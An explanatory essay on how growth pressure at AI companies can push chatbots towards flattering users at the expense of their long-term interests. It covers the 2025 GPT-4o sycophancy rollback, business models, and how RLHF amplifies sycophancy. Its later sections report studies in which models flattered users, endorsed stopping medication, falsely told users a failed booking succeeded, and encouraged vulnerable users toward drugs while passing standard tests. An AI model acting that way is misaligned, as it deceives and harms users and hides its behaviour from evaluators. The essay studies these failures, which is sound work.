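# Conflicts Between Growth Pressure and Users' Long-Term Interests in AI Companies

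## What does it mean for growth to conflict with users' long-term interests?

AI companies such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, need to add users and revenue quickly. Their growth conflicts with users' long-term interests when a company gains from something in its product that users later wish they had done without. Suppose a person asks a chatbot to judge a bad business plan. If the chatbot praises the plan, the person enjoys the praise, clicks the thumbs-up button and comes back the next day with more questions. If it points out that hardly anyone will buy the product and that the person could lose their savings, they close the window and perhaps try a competitor's chatbot. The flattering answer looks better in the company's records, although the frank one might have saved the person a lot of money.

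Something close to this happened in April 2025, after OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model it used in ChatGPT. Willison (2025), a software developer who blogs about AI, highlighted a Reddit user who planned to sell literal "shit on a stick". The model called the idea genius and, judging by the title of the user's post, urged them to invest $30,000 in it. That user seems to have been more amused than deceived. Other reports were more serious. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* mentions a message that endorsed a user's decision to stop taking medication. This behaviour is usually called sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of accuracy or their interests.

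In experiments, users reliably approve of flattering answers, but the evidence that flattery makes them return more often is weaker. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated flattering answers about 9% higher in quality than non-flattering ones, both when they read about hypothetical situations and when they talked to a model live. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues had 500 people try unlabeled flattering, neutral and challenging chatbots, and 54.6% said they would most want to keep talking to the flattering one. That preference may not lead to more use. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), users rated an objective chatbot well below the most flattering one on respect (3.66 against 4.47), but exchanged about as many messages with each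 (3.57 rounds per discussion with the objective chatbot and 3.28 with the most flattering one). The effect of flattery on time spent probably depends on the task.

### What companies count

A company faces growth pressure when investors, rivals or costs push it to increase its users, usage or revenue quickly. Costs weigh heavily on AI companies because computing power is expensive and they must commit to it years ahead. *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, by OpenAI's finance chief (Friar, 2026), describes a cycle in which computing power yields better models, which attract users, who bring in revenue to pay for more computing power. Between 2023 and 2025, OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $2 billion to more than $20 billion, and its computing capacity grew at nearly the same rate. A company that relies on growing revenue to pay for computing power cannot easily let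 growth slow for a year.

A company can also miss its growth targets while growing very fast. Hess (2026), in *OpenAI's ChatGPT about to reach 1B weekly users*, reports that OpenAI had meant to reach one billion weekly users by the end of 2025 and was only approaching that number the following July. Faisal (2026), in *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*, reports that it had about 1.2 billion by December 2026, of whom roughly one in twelve paid.

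Companies track their growth with a few measures. Engagement is how much people use a product, measured by, for example, messages sent, time spent or days active. Retention is the share of users who still use the product after a given time. Daily active users are the number of different people who use it on a given day, and weekly active users are the same count over a week. These counts are approximate because one person with several accounts or devices can be counted more than once, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users*.

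The larger difficulty is that these are all proxy measures, which are easy to count and stand in for things that matter but are hard to count. A thumbs-up stands in for a good answer, and a return visit for a product worth returning to. Companies rely on such measures most when they choose between versions of a product, often through an A/B test, which gives two versions to random groups of users and compares their behaviour. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how, before a general release, the company gave a new ChatGPT model to a small number of users and looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, preferences between answers shown side by side, and patterns of use.

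Suppose a company ran such a test on the business-plan question, and 60% of people who got the flattering version returned within a week, compared with 57% of those who got the frank version. The company would see that difference within days, but it would not see the money that some people in the first group went on to lose, because those losses would come months later and the company has no access to their bank accounts. Including more users in the test would make the three-point difference more certain, but the company still wouldn't see the losses.

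### What people choose, what they say they want, and what they would endorse

A test of this kind records what people choose in the moment. Inferring what people want from what they choose, which economists call "revealed preference", often goes wrong in ordinary life. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) gives the example of a party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host could conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, when the guest may be hoping that someone will move it out of reach.

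One remedy would be to ask people what they want, but their answers can differ from their choices. In another study, Ibrahim and colleagues asked 228 people with a personal problem how much they would value various kinds of support, either from someone close to them or from an AI system. People wanted understanding and reassurance far more from friends and family than from AI, but showed no clear preference between the two for practical advice and new perspectives. These answers suggest that people look to a chatbot mainly for advice. Yet when the 500 participants in the later study chose among chatbots, those who preferred the flattering one tended to explain that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who preferred the challenging one tended to mention objective advice. The two groups were different and answered different questions, so the comparison does not show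 that anyone contradicted themselves. It does suggest that a company building what people ask for in a survey would end up with a different product from one building what they pick in a trial.

A user's long-term interest is what the user would endorse on reflection, knowing the lasting effects of using the product. Neither surveys nor trials settle what that is. Knowing the lasting effects matters because some take weeks to appear. Ibrahim and colleagues also ran a three-week experiment, in which people who regularly discussed personal matters with a flattering chatbot reported slightly lower satisfaction with their real-world social lives than people who used a neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). The participants did not spend less time with others, but they could not have taken this difference in satisfaction into account during a pleasant first conversation.

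Long-term interest in this sense is still the user's own judgement, made with better information. It does not always favour the harsher answer. Someone who has already had four honest opinions on their business plan, and wants some encouragement the evening before opening the shop, may be glad of it a year later. People disagree about how anyone could establish what a user would endorse, and about who should have the last word. The person with the bad plan is a simpler case. They respond best to praise, but if asked, they would say they want an honest opinion, and after losing the money they would wish they had got one.

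### Growth and benefit often coincide

Growth and benefit to users usually go together, because people keep using products that help them. A chatbot that fixes a spreadsheet formula on the first attempt helps its user, who then brings it the next formula. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) found that people use ChatGPT more often, and for a wider range of tasks, the longer they have had it. Presumably they tried it on one task, found that it worked and moved on to others. Kleinberg and colleagues also allow for this in their party example, where a host who keeps refilling the salad bowl does no harm.

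Rising use is therefore decent evidence that a product has some value to people. It is much weaker evidence about the value of any particular feature or model behavior, since a chatbot can be very useful overall and still flatter people about their business plans. OpenAI's usage totals would rise whether or not its chatbot flattered users.

### How AI companies earn money, and what each kind of income rewards

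How much a company gains from additional use depends on who pays it and for what. Friar lists OpenAI's sources of income as consumer and workplace subscriptions, usage-based fees, advertising and commerce. Other AI companies get income from some of the same sources, in different proportions.

Under a flat subscription, heavy use is costly to the company. To use invented figures again, at $20 a month, a subscriber whose questions cost $4 to answer leaves the company $16, while one whose questions cost $30 loses it $10. The ideal subscriber renews every month and asks little, so the company has a reason to retain customers but keep their conversations short. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI was losing money on its ChatGPT Pro subscription and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, was considering charges based on usage. But people cancel subscriptions they seldom use, so the company also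 has a reason to make use habitual. Friar writes that as use turns from "novelty to habit" it becomes deeper and more persistent, and that this predictability strengthens the company's economics.

With usage fees, the company earns more from heavy users than from light ones. It charges for each token, a fragment of text a few letters long that the model reads or writes. If it charges 50% more than its costs, the light user above pays $6 and leaves a profit of $2, while the heavy user pays $45 and leaves $15. GitHub (2026), which sells the programming assistant Copilot, explained why it switched to charging by usage. Under the old plans, a quick question and a coding session of several hours could cost a customer the same, and GitHub absorbed much of the difference. From 1 June 2026, its $10 plan came with $10 worth of credits, which customers use up as the model works. Customers who run out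 can buy more, so long sessions that once only added to GitHub's costs can now bring in extra revenue.

Usage fees can reward an AI company when its model uses more tokens than a task needs, but customers who pay by the token have a reason to check their bills. Businesses supply roughly 80% of Anthropic's revenue, and its business model has shifted towards charging for consumption, as Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* explains. Anthropic's prospectus, the document a company files with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public, puts the cost of a task with Claude Opus 5.5 at 40% less than with Opus 5, according to Rijo (2026), in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*. Anthropic probably wouldn't advertise that if it simply wanted to increase the bill for each task. It seems to be betting that cheaper tasks will bring it more of them.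 Pressure from customers works where they can tell what a finished task ought to cost, which is easier for a software team than for someone talking through a divorce.

A company that sells advertising earns more when more people use its product, stay longer, and are in a mood to buy. Chatbot companies have an obvious reason to want this income, since about eleven in twelve of ChatGPT's weekly users pay nothing and every answer they get costs money. Advertising also has a respectable defence. Friar argued at Davos in January 2026, when OpenAI was adding advertisements to ChatGPT, that the company's mission is not only for people "who can pay", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CFO Defends Ads in ChatGPT as ‘Strong Business Model’* (2026). But an extra hour of idle conversation brings in money more directly under advertising than under any other way of charging.

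Under business contracts, the buyer and the user are different people. An employer buys access for its staff, priced per user, by usage or both, and renews if the work gets done. GitHub's business customers pay $19 a month for each user, and their administrators can set budgets and cap spending. An employer has little reason to pay for flattery or small talk, but its interests are not the same as its employees'. A tool that speeds up this quarter's work while a junior programmer's skills decline could suit the employer for quite some time.

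Few companies rely on only one of these revenue sources. Friar describes ChatGPT's free tier, paid for by advertising and commerce, as the part that "drives broad adoption". Free users who form a habit are the most likely to subscribe later, so a company that loses money on its heaviest subscribers can still have good reason to want heavy use among everyone else.

### Conflict of interest, harmful decision, honest mistake

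People arguing about AI companies often confuse conflicts of interest, harmful decisions and honest mistakes. Someone has a conflict of interest when they are supposed to serve another person but stand to gain from serving them less well. A doctor who owns a share of a laboratory has one whenever she orders a test there, even when the test is necessary. A harmful decision is a choice that leaves people worse off, whatever the reason for it. An honest mistake is a choice that its makers believed, on the evidence they had, to be good for the people it affected. It may still be a harmful decision, and a conflict of interest may have contributed to it.

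Conflicts of interest, harmful decisions and honest mistakes also require different evidence. The evidence for a conflict of interest is how a company earns money and what it rewards its staff for. The evidence for a harmful decision is its effect on users, and the evidence for an honest mistake is what the people responsible knew at the time.

The GPT-4o update has elements of all three. ChatGPT benefited from users liking its answers both before and after the update. OpenAI trained the new version partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and its automated evaluations and A/B tests looked good. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the release process included no test for sycophancy. In late April 2025, OpenAI decided to launch the model because the users who tried it had reacted well. It began a full rollback three days after completing the rollout,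 and later described the launch as "the wrong call". *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the affair, blamed too much weight on short-term feedback.

This account comes from OpenAI itself, and companies would rather admit to a mistake than to a bad motive. But it is fairly credible, because OpenAI volunteered that it had released the model despite its testers' doubts, and it withdrew the model even though test users had liked it. Embarrassment may have sped up the withdrawal, since several journalists who wanted to write about the problem had by then contacted Willison. Nothing in the published account suggests that anyone at OpenAI set out to harm users for the sake of growth.

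The conflict of interest persists even when staff act in good faith, because the incentive affects which mistakes get through. If a new version is too blunt, users dislike it and it tests poorly, so the company fixes it before release, while a version that flatters too much tests well and is released to everyone. Staff who want the best for users will therefore still release more flattering mistakes than blunt ones if they judge their work by these measures.

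## Why would a company that needs its users act against them?

Even a selfish company has a reason to treat its customers well, because it can expect to lose those it harms. But that reason is weak if the people running the company are judged on this quarter's results and the customers won't leave until next year, and it disappears if the customers never find out about the harm. Customers may also keep using a product they would rather use less, or stay because switching to a rival is too much trouble. All of this can happen without anyone at the company wishing users ill, and the more urgently the company needs to grow, the more it matters.

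### How much growth the companies need

Anthropic's need for growth became much easier to judge when it filed its prospectus on 26 October 2026. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* that its revenue rose from $41 million in 2023 to $4.6 billion in 2025, and then to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. A week later, Anthropic amended the prospectus to add the third quarter. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that the company took in $17 billion that quarter and spent $17.5 billion, for an operating loss of $567 million.

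Anthropic's net losses, $80.7 billion for the first half of the year and $23.3 billion for the third quarter, are mostly an accounting effect. Investors held notes convertible into Anthropic shares. As the company became more valuable, so did the notes, and Anthropic had to record the increase as a loss although it paid nobody that money.

The pressure comes mainly from what Anthropic has promised to spend. Its commitments total $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure. According to AdValorem's investor note *Anthropic's Amended S-1* (2026), $69.8 billion is due in the twelve months after September 2026, and nearly half of the total is due before the end of 2030. Four quarters of revenue at the third quarter's level would bring in about $68 billion, slightly less than that first year of payments, and Anthropic would still have to pay its staff. After that year, the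 payments would average more than $100 billion a year through 2030.

The total is somewhat uncertain because about $213.8 billion of it concerns deals with termination rights or conditions that must be met before they start. But it also leaves out another $150 billion to $175 billion in estimated payments for computing power, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) points out.

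Anthropic has plenty of money for now. At the end of September it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit. On 18 November it priced 980 million shares at $83 each for its stock market listing (Anthropic, 2026). According to Krudy (2026), in *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut*, the sale raised $81 billion and valued the company at $1.5 trillion. Nearly all the money went to Anthropic rather than to earlier shareholders. The shares closed their first day at just over $97, as Stan (2026) reports in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, describes a profitable company that has spent very little of what it raised, and its positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026 supports this. Anthropic could probably survive a bad quarter or two, but a few slow years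 would be more dangerous because its commitments and its share price are both based on expected growth.

OpenAI has less room to give up revenue. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) reports that the company took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, almost 50% more than in the second. Its adjusted operating loss, which leaves out some costs, still grew from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion. OpenAI therefore lost about $1.09 for every dollar of revenue, down from $1.50 the quarter before.

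Investors have become harder to persuade. In September, OpenAI set out to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. It later settled for up to $20 billion at $1.25 trillion, and had secured about $11 billion by early December, according to *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* (Faisal, 2026). The full $20 billion would cover less than two quarters of operating losses at the latest rate, although an operating loss is not the same as cash spent. The lower valuation is still nearly 50% higher than the company's June valuation of $852 billion, so new investors are paying for a lot of future growth.

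OpenAI's spending plans are harder to pin down than Anthropic's. In November 2025, Altman put its commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years, but OpenAI has not published a prospectus, so outsiders can't check how much of that was binding or what has changed since. It submitted a confidential draft to the regulator in June 2026, but said that going public might take a while because some of its plans were "likely easier as a private company" (CBS News, *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*). That November, its president, Greg Brockman, said OpenAI expected to be ready in 2027 (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*). *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (EconoTimes, 2026) narrows this to the first half of the year.

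### Impatience

When a company compares two versions of a product, the date it chooses for the comparison can decide which one wins. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company tries two versions of a chatbot on 1,000 new users each. Version A is frank and keeps 95% of its remaining users each month. Version B is flattering and keeps 97% a month for the first six months, then 90% a month as people begin to notice that its advice has served them badly.

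| End of month | Still using A | Still using B | Months of use so far per original user, A | Months of use so far per original user, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 735 | 833 | 5.0 | 5.4 |
| 8 | 663 | 675 | 6.4 | 6.8 |
| 9 | 630 | 607 | 7.0 | 7.4 |
| 12 | 540 | 443 | 8.7 | 8.9 |
| 24 | 292 | 125 | 13.5 | 11.8 |

Version B has more active users until month 8, and its early surplus keeps it ahead in total use at the end of the first year, by 8.9 to 8.7. If every user brings in the same revenue each month, a manager responsible for the first year's revenue should release B, while one responsible for two years' revenue should release A, which by then leads by 13.5 to 11.8.

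B is favoured when the person making the decision has a cut-off date, after which nothing counts for them. The ordinary preference for money now over money later is too weak to explain the choice. Over the long run, B is the better choice only for a company that values a dollar about 13% less for every month it has to wait, so that a dollar in a year's time is worth about 18 cents today. Even investors in risky start-ups are not that impatient.

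AI companies face many cut-off dates. OpenAI spent the autumn of 2026 trying to fill a funding round, and Anthropic went from public filing to first day of trading in 24 days. The price investors pay can depend on user numbers from just before such a date, but not on how many users leave six months later. OpenAI's internal "Code Orange" of October 2025 set a similar deadline, with a target for daily users by the end of that year.

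Fast growth also makes the problem harder to see. Suppose the company recruits 1,000 new users every month instead of only once. It would then have more active users with B through month 13, because recent arrivals, who are still happy, make up for the older users who leave. If sign-ups grew by more than about 15% a month, B's total would stay ahead for as long as that growth lasted. A company could detect the problem by tracking each month's new users separately, but it wouldn't see B's retention drop until month seven, after using the flattering version for half a year.

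Now that Anthropic is a public company, it has to report its results every three months, which could make it focus even more on the short term. It has already faced some of this pressure. When its revenue grew 47% in the third quarter, which would be excellent for almost any other company, Nolan's headline was that growth had slowed, from 144% the quarter before. In theory, a stock market should encourage patience, because a share is a claim on all of a company's future profits. Investors would mark the shares down at once if they could see that users were about to leave version B. But they would need to know how many of the users who joined each month are still there, and companies seldom publish that.

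### Harm that users cannot see

In the example above, users eventually noticed that B was bad for them. If they never notice, B keeps 97% of them every month. After two years, it has had 16.8 months of use per original user, compared with 13.5 for A. Over the full time people use the two versions, the totals are about 32 months for B and 19 for A. B's advantage grows the further ahead the company plans, so a patient company has more reason to release it than an impatient one. Urging companies to think long term helps only if harming users eventually hurts the company.

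Some products are hard to judge even after you've used them. Economists call these credence goods, a term that Michael Darby and Edi Karni introduced in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973). When a garage replaces a part, the driver can tell that the car runs but not whether it needed the part, so the garage can sell unnecessary repairs to satisfied customers for years.

Users can't easily judge much of the advice they get from chatbots. A programmer who asks for a function can run it and see at least whether it works, but someone who asks whether to leave their husband can't compare the life they went on to have with the one they would have had after different advice. In the three-week experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, the researchers could detect the flattering chatbot's small effect on social satisfaction by comparing the averages of two groups, but individual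 participants couldn't, because they had no way to know how satisfied they would have been without that chatbot.

Buyers could discover some other costs but usually don't, because the seller hides them. Xavier Gabaix and David Laibson called these shrouded attributes in a 2006 paper, and argued that competition may fail to expose them. In the standard example, a printer costs $100 to make but sells for $60, and the maker recovers the difference through overpriced ink. An honest rival charges $100 for its printer and a fair price for ink. The rival could run advertisements explaining the trick, but people who understood them would buy the $60 printer and get their ink somewhere else. The rival would be paying to send customers to its competitor, so it doesn't run the advertisements.

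Something similar could happen with flattery. Suppose a company that sells a frank chatbot for $20 a month warns everyone that a free competitor flatters its users. Some of those users will tell the free chatbot to be blunt and keep using it. Less attentive users, who see the advertisements or later pay for a subscription, help cover the cost of serving them. The parallel with printers holds only as long as the instruction works. If the free chatbot began flattering again after a few messages, users who had learned about the problem would have a reason to leave, and its paid rival would have a reason to tell them about it.

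### Users who act against their own preferences

People also overuse products whose harms they know. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, who came up with the example of the guest and the potato chips, built a mathematical model of this that divides a person's decisions between two processes, which psychologists call system 1 and system 2. System 2 is deliberate and judges whether a product is worth opening. System 1 is impulsive, and once the product is open, it can move the person from one item to the next without any input from system 2. In the model, the company wants to make its users happy but can observe only how much they use the product.

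A simplified example with invented numbers shows what can go wrong. A user wants one answer from a chatbot. The answer is worth $10 to them, and each exchange of messages takes $1 worth of their time. After every exchange, there is some chance that they will continue on impulse, even though another exchange adds nothing. If that chance is 50%, the average conversation lasts two exchanges and leaves the user $8 better off. At 80%, it lasts five exchanges and the user gains $5. At 90%, it lasts ten and the user gains nothing. If the company makes the chatbot any harder to put down than that, a user thinking deliberately (using system 2) will decide not to open it, and use will fall to zero.

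The company would see conversations get steadily longer, which it could easily take for progress, and then the user would leave. Kleinberg and colleagues call this pattern going "cold turkey". They also show that longer use is sometimes a good sign, so the company can't judge from length alone whether users are benefiting. If it had added useful follow-up suggestions instead, conversations might also have grown from two exchanges to five while the user's gain went up.

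The threat of quitting gives users only a little protection in this model. System 2 stays as long as the product is better than nothing, so a company can use up most of the $8 without losing anyone.

Users could try to do better by choosing strategically, as someone might skip a song they like so that a music app stops suggesting it at work. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) works out when this succeeds. System 2 again decides whether to engage, and system 1 decides for how long. Users move first by committing to a pattern of accepting and refusing what they are offered, and an algorithm responds with whatever produces the most engagement given that pattern. Economists call this a Stackelberg game.

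Suppose a chatbot has a flattering mode, in which conversations last ten exchanges on average, and a frank mode, in which they last four. One user benefits more from the frank mode. If they accept every conversation, the algorithm gains ten exchanges from flattery and four from frankness, so it always flatters. To change this, the user must accept fewer than 40% of flattering conversations, so that flattery yields fewer than four exchanges on average. Each time they refuse one, the user loses whatever help it would still have given.

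That sacrifice pays off only for users who look far enough ahead to count the frank conversations they will get later. Shirali proves that there is a critical horizon, which can be long. Users who plan beyond it can steer the algorithm towards what they want, while those who don't end up adapting to what the algorithm is built to maximise. The algorithm also starts with a guess based on all users, so people who really do prefer the flattering mode make it harder for the rest to show that they don't.

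According to the paper, a dislike button can help even if clicking it does nothing else for users. It shrinks the critical horizon considerably, because users no longer have to give up the whole conversation to show their disapproval.

These are proofs about idealised users, and the paper reports no experiment with real ones. Hardly anyone refuses six conversations in ten to change how a chatbot behaves, so real users are probably worse at steering than the ones in the model. One advantage of chatbots over video feeds is that people can type that they want a frank answer. The argument also applies to algorithms that don't maximise conversation length. Shirali notes that the same mathematics covers a model built to maximise human approval, which is closer to the thumbs-up clicks that OpenAI used in training GPT-4o.

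### Competition and the cost of leaving

A switching cost is anything a customer loses by moving to a rival, such as money, time or saved work. When switching costs are high, companies have a reason to attract customers with a bargain and make their profit later, when leaving has become inconvenient. A company can lose money on new users for some time and still make a profit overall if enough of them stay.

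AI companies are keeping prices down. Nolan reports that lower prices for new models and contract discounts cost Anthropic about $600 million in revenue between the second and third quarters of 2026, and Dina relays Bloomberg's view that aggressive price cuts helped OpenAI recover. Most ChatGPT users pay nothing. This doesn't prove that either company is trying to trap its users. OpenAI's losses also include spending on research and training future models, and prices can fall simply because answers have become cheaper to produce. But the companies will eventually have to earn back what they are spending, and that will be easier if users find it hard to leave.

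Stored memory is one reason users find it hard to leave a chatbot. A chatbot that has kept notes on someone's job, health and family gives them better answers than one without that information, but this benefit also ties them to the company. Suppose a rival's chatbot would be worth $3 a month more to this person, but they would pay $30 to avoid explaining their whole situation again. Switching would take ten months to become worthwhile, so someone who thinks only four months ahead will stay. The company can therefore offer a slightly worse chatbot than its competitors without losing them. Users can reduce the effort of switching by asking the chatbot to write out its stored notes and pasting them into another one. This works reasonably well for a list of allergies, but less well for someone who has come to think of the chatbot as a friend.

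Switching costs can also keep the flattering chatbot in the retention example from losing its lead. After six months, version B had 833 users left and version A had 735. If stored memory raised B's later retention from 90% to 95%, the two versions would lose users at the same rate from then on, and A would never catch up. Users would be just as disappointed in B's advice as before, but fewer would leave.

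In such a market, competition can make matters worse. A company that releases a frank chatbot while its rivals release flattering ones will lose users in the first few months. It might hope to win them back once they become disappointed, but by then they will have half a year of history with a rival's chatbot. Even a company that would prefer a market of frank chatbots may decide that it would lose too many users by releasing one first.

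### Do reputation, competition and paying customers keep companies in line?

The usual reply is that companies that treat people badly get a bad name, lose business to better rivals and get complaints from their paying customers. Good evidence supports this where customers can see what they are getting. OpenAI withdrew the flattering GPT-4o update within days, after users had publicly posted examples of its behaviour. In Mowshowitz's account, Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter of 2026 followed several models that people disliked, while OpenAI had released an impressive one. Customers evidently moved a lot of spending between the two companies within a few months, so switching can't have been very difficult or expensive for them.

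Those customers were largely businesses. *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic has more than 11,900 customers that each brought in at least $100,000 over twelve months. Most of OpenAI's revenue now also comes from businesses. A customer of that size can give two models the same hundred tasks and count the errors before it renews a contract, so it can measure what an individual has to take on trust. But it will measure what it cares about, which may not include whether its junior staff are losing their skills.

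Concern for its reputation can restrain an impatient company if the harm comes out before the date the company is focused on, such as its next funding round. A scandal in the first week hurts that round, but disappointment that sets in after seven months comes too late to affect it. Annual contracts help because they make a company care about at least the next renewal. Competition alone doesn't help much, because rival companies tend to raise money and report results on similar schedules.

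All three mostly fail against hidden harm. Customers can't punish a company for harm they don't know about, and neither reputation nor payment reveals it to them. Someone else has to find the harm first, as researchers did when they compared flattering and neutral chatbots over three weeks. Once such results are public, a frank competitor can use them in its advertising, although Gabaix and Laibson's argument suggests that this may not win it many customers.

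Competition is more effective against inconsistent preferences. In the example of the $10 answer, the user put up with the chatbot as long as it was better than nothing. If a rival's version leaves them $6 better off, they have a reason to switch as soon as their current chatbot's benefit falls below $6. Paying may help too, because a monthly bill gives users an occasion to consider, using system 2, whether the product is worth it. But competition protects people only when they choose deliberately between products. When they choose between two free chatbots in an idle moment, they rely mostly on system 1 and tend to pick the one that is harder to put down.

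Switching costs limit competition to new customers, who still get good offers because they can go elsewhere without losing anything. Existing customers benefit too if the company can't treat them differently from new ones, or if they can take their history with them. A software team that reaches its models through a standard interface can change supplier in an afternoon. Someone who has spent a year telling a free chatbot about their marriage would have to tell the story again to a new one. They also get no bill that might make them question the service, and they can't compare the results of following its advice with the results of following a competitor's.

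## How does growth pressure get into the way a model is trained?

Companies use people's ratings both to train their chatbots and to choose between finished versions. If people tend to rate flattering answers more highly, training on those ratings makes the model more flattering, even if nobody at the company wanted that. A company that needs to grow has a good reason to train on its own users' ratings, since they cost nothing and show whether customers are happy.

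### From ratings to a reward signal

A language model first learns to predict text, then learns from examples of good answers. OpenAI's longer post-mortem on the GPT-4o update describes the next stage, reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, each answer gets a score called a reward signal, and the company adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI combines several reward signals, including ones that reflect whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The weight of each signal affects how the model behaves.

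People could never rate every answer a model writes during training. Companies therefore collect a limited number of ratings and train a second model, the reward model, to predict what people would say about the rest. Typically, people see two answers to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer. A formula called the Bradley-Terry model links their choices to scores:

Probability that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

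If two answers have the same score, people are expected to pick each of them half the time. If 60% of people prefer a flattering verdict on a business plan to a frank one, the flattering one has to score about 0.41 higher.

Training can turn that small lead into a large one. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows this mathematically for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In the paper's idealised version of training, the company multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(β × score), then rescales the results so they add up to 100%. The number β measures how hard the company pushes for high scores rather than keeping the model close to its earlier behaviour. The table applies this to the business plan, with invented starting points.

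| β | Share of flattering answers if the model starts at 30% | Share if it starts at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39% | 1.5% |
| 5 | 76% | 7% |
| 10 | 96% | 37% |

With β at 10, the first model flatters people 96% of the time, although four in ten of its raters preferred the frank answer. The second model changes less because it starts with few flattering answers. Shapira and colleagues point out that training has almost nothing to amplify when a model is confident of the facts regardless of what the user believes.

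A cautious first attempt could also mislead a company. Suppose the reward model gives every frank answer a score of 1. Flattering answers score 0, except for one in a hundred that is charming enough to score 3. If 30% of answers are flattering before training, light training (β = 1) reduces the share to 16%, and the company might conclude that its reward signal discourages flattery. Heavier training (β = 3) instead raises the share to 64%, because it favours the few answers with extreme scores. Shapira and colleagues prove that such reversals are possible.

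Companies can get the same effect without changing the model by having it write several answers and showing the user the highest-scoring one. If flattering answers always score slightly higher, picking the best of four raises their share from 30% to 76%. The size of the lead doesn't matter because the ranking alone determines which answer the user sees.

In computational experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that reward models often scored agreeing with a user's false belief higher than correcting it, and that this shifted behaviour in every set-up they tried. They also derive a remedy that subtracts just enough from the score of agreeing answers to stop training from making the model more sycophantic. In the business-plan example, the penalty would be 0.41 points, and the model would still flatter people 30% of the time, as it did before training. The company would also need to know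 which beliefs are false, which is easier to establish for arithmetic than for a business plan.

Some training avoids the problem because a computer can check the answer. If a program passes its tests or a proof checker accepts a proof, the reward doesn't have to depend on whether anyone liked the answer, but no similar checker exists for advice about a marriage.

### Why quick ratings favour agreement

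In 2023, Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in several commercial chatbots. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), they also examined existing preference data and found that people were more likely to prefer answers that matched their own views. The 2026 paper adds that the state a person is in while rating can also distort their choices, even when agreement isn't an issue.

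Timing is another problem with ratings, as it is with A/B tests, because people click the thumbs-up button long before they know how the advice turned out. Users also can't see everything a chatbot does. If it searches three sources and ignores the one that disagrees with the user, the user rates only the answer on the screen.

Paid reviewers have less reason than users to favour flattery, since the business plan they are reading about isn't theirs. According to leaked documents described in *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026), OpenAI has people read users' prompts to improve its models. But reviewers cost money, and some of the chats they read contain sensitive personal information. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) lists the attractions of using customers' clicks instead: they are free, they let a company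 train continuously, and training on them can increase use of the product.

### An early warning from simulated users

Williams and colleagues used simulated users to test what such training might do. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model with ordinary safety training. The model talked with the simulated users, who gave thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. The researchers retrained it on those ratings and repeated the process several times.

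In one scenario, the user wanted to book a trip, but the booking tool returned an error that only the model could see. Users tended to give bad ratings when they heard about the error, so the model learned to tell them the booking had gone through. Sometimes it tried to talk them out of travelling instead. In another scenario, users described a temptation, such as taking drugs, and rewarded the model for encouraging them, which it learned to do within a few rounds of training.

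The researchers then made only 2% of users in the second scenario respond well to encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from background information and encouraged them, while giving everyone else sensible advice. A company that looked at average ratings would have seen a small improvement, and a random sample of fifty conversations would have contained, on average, one bad one.

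Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language often failed to detect the change. Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Mixing in ordinary safety training improved the model's scores on safety tests but did little to stop the harmful behaviour. Using another AI model to filter bad conversations out of the training data worked somewhat better, but the trained model sometimes learned subtler manipulation.

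These results show what such training can do under favourable and quite artificial conditions. The researchers had another model write descriptions implying that the susceptible users were gullible or over-dependent on the chatbot, which made them easy to recognise. Real users don't come with such descriptions, but a chatbot that remembers months of someone's conversations may have something close to one.

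### The GPT-4o update

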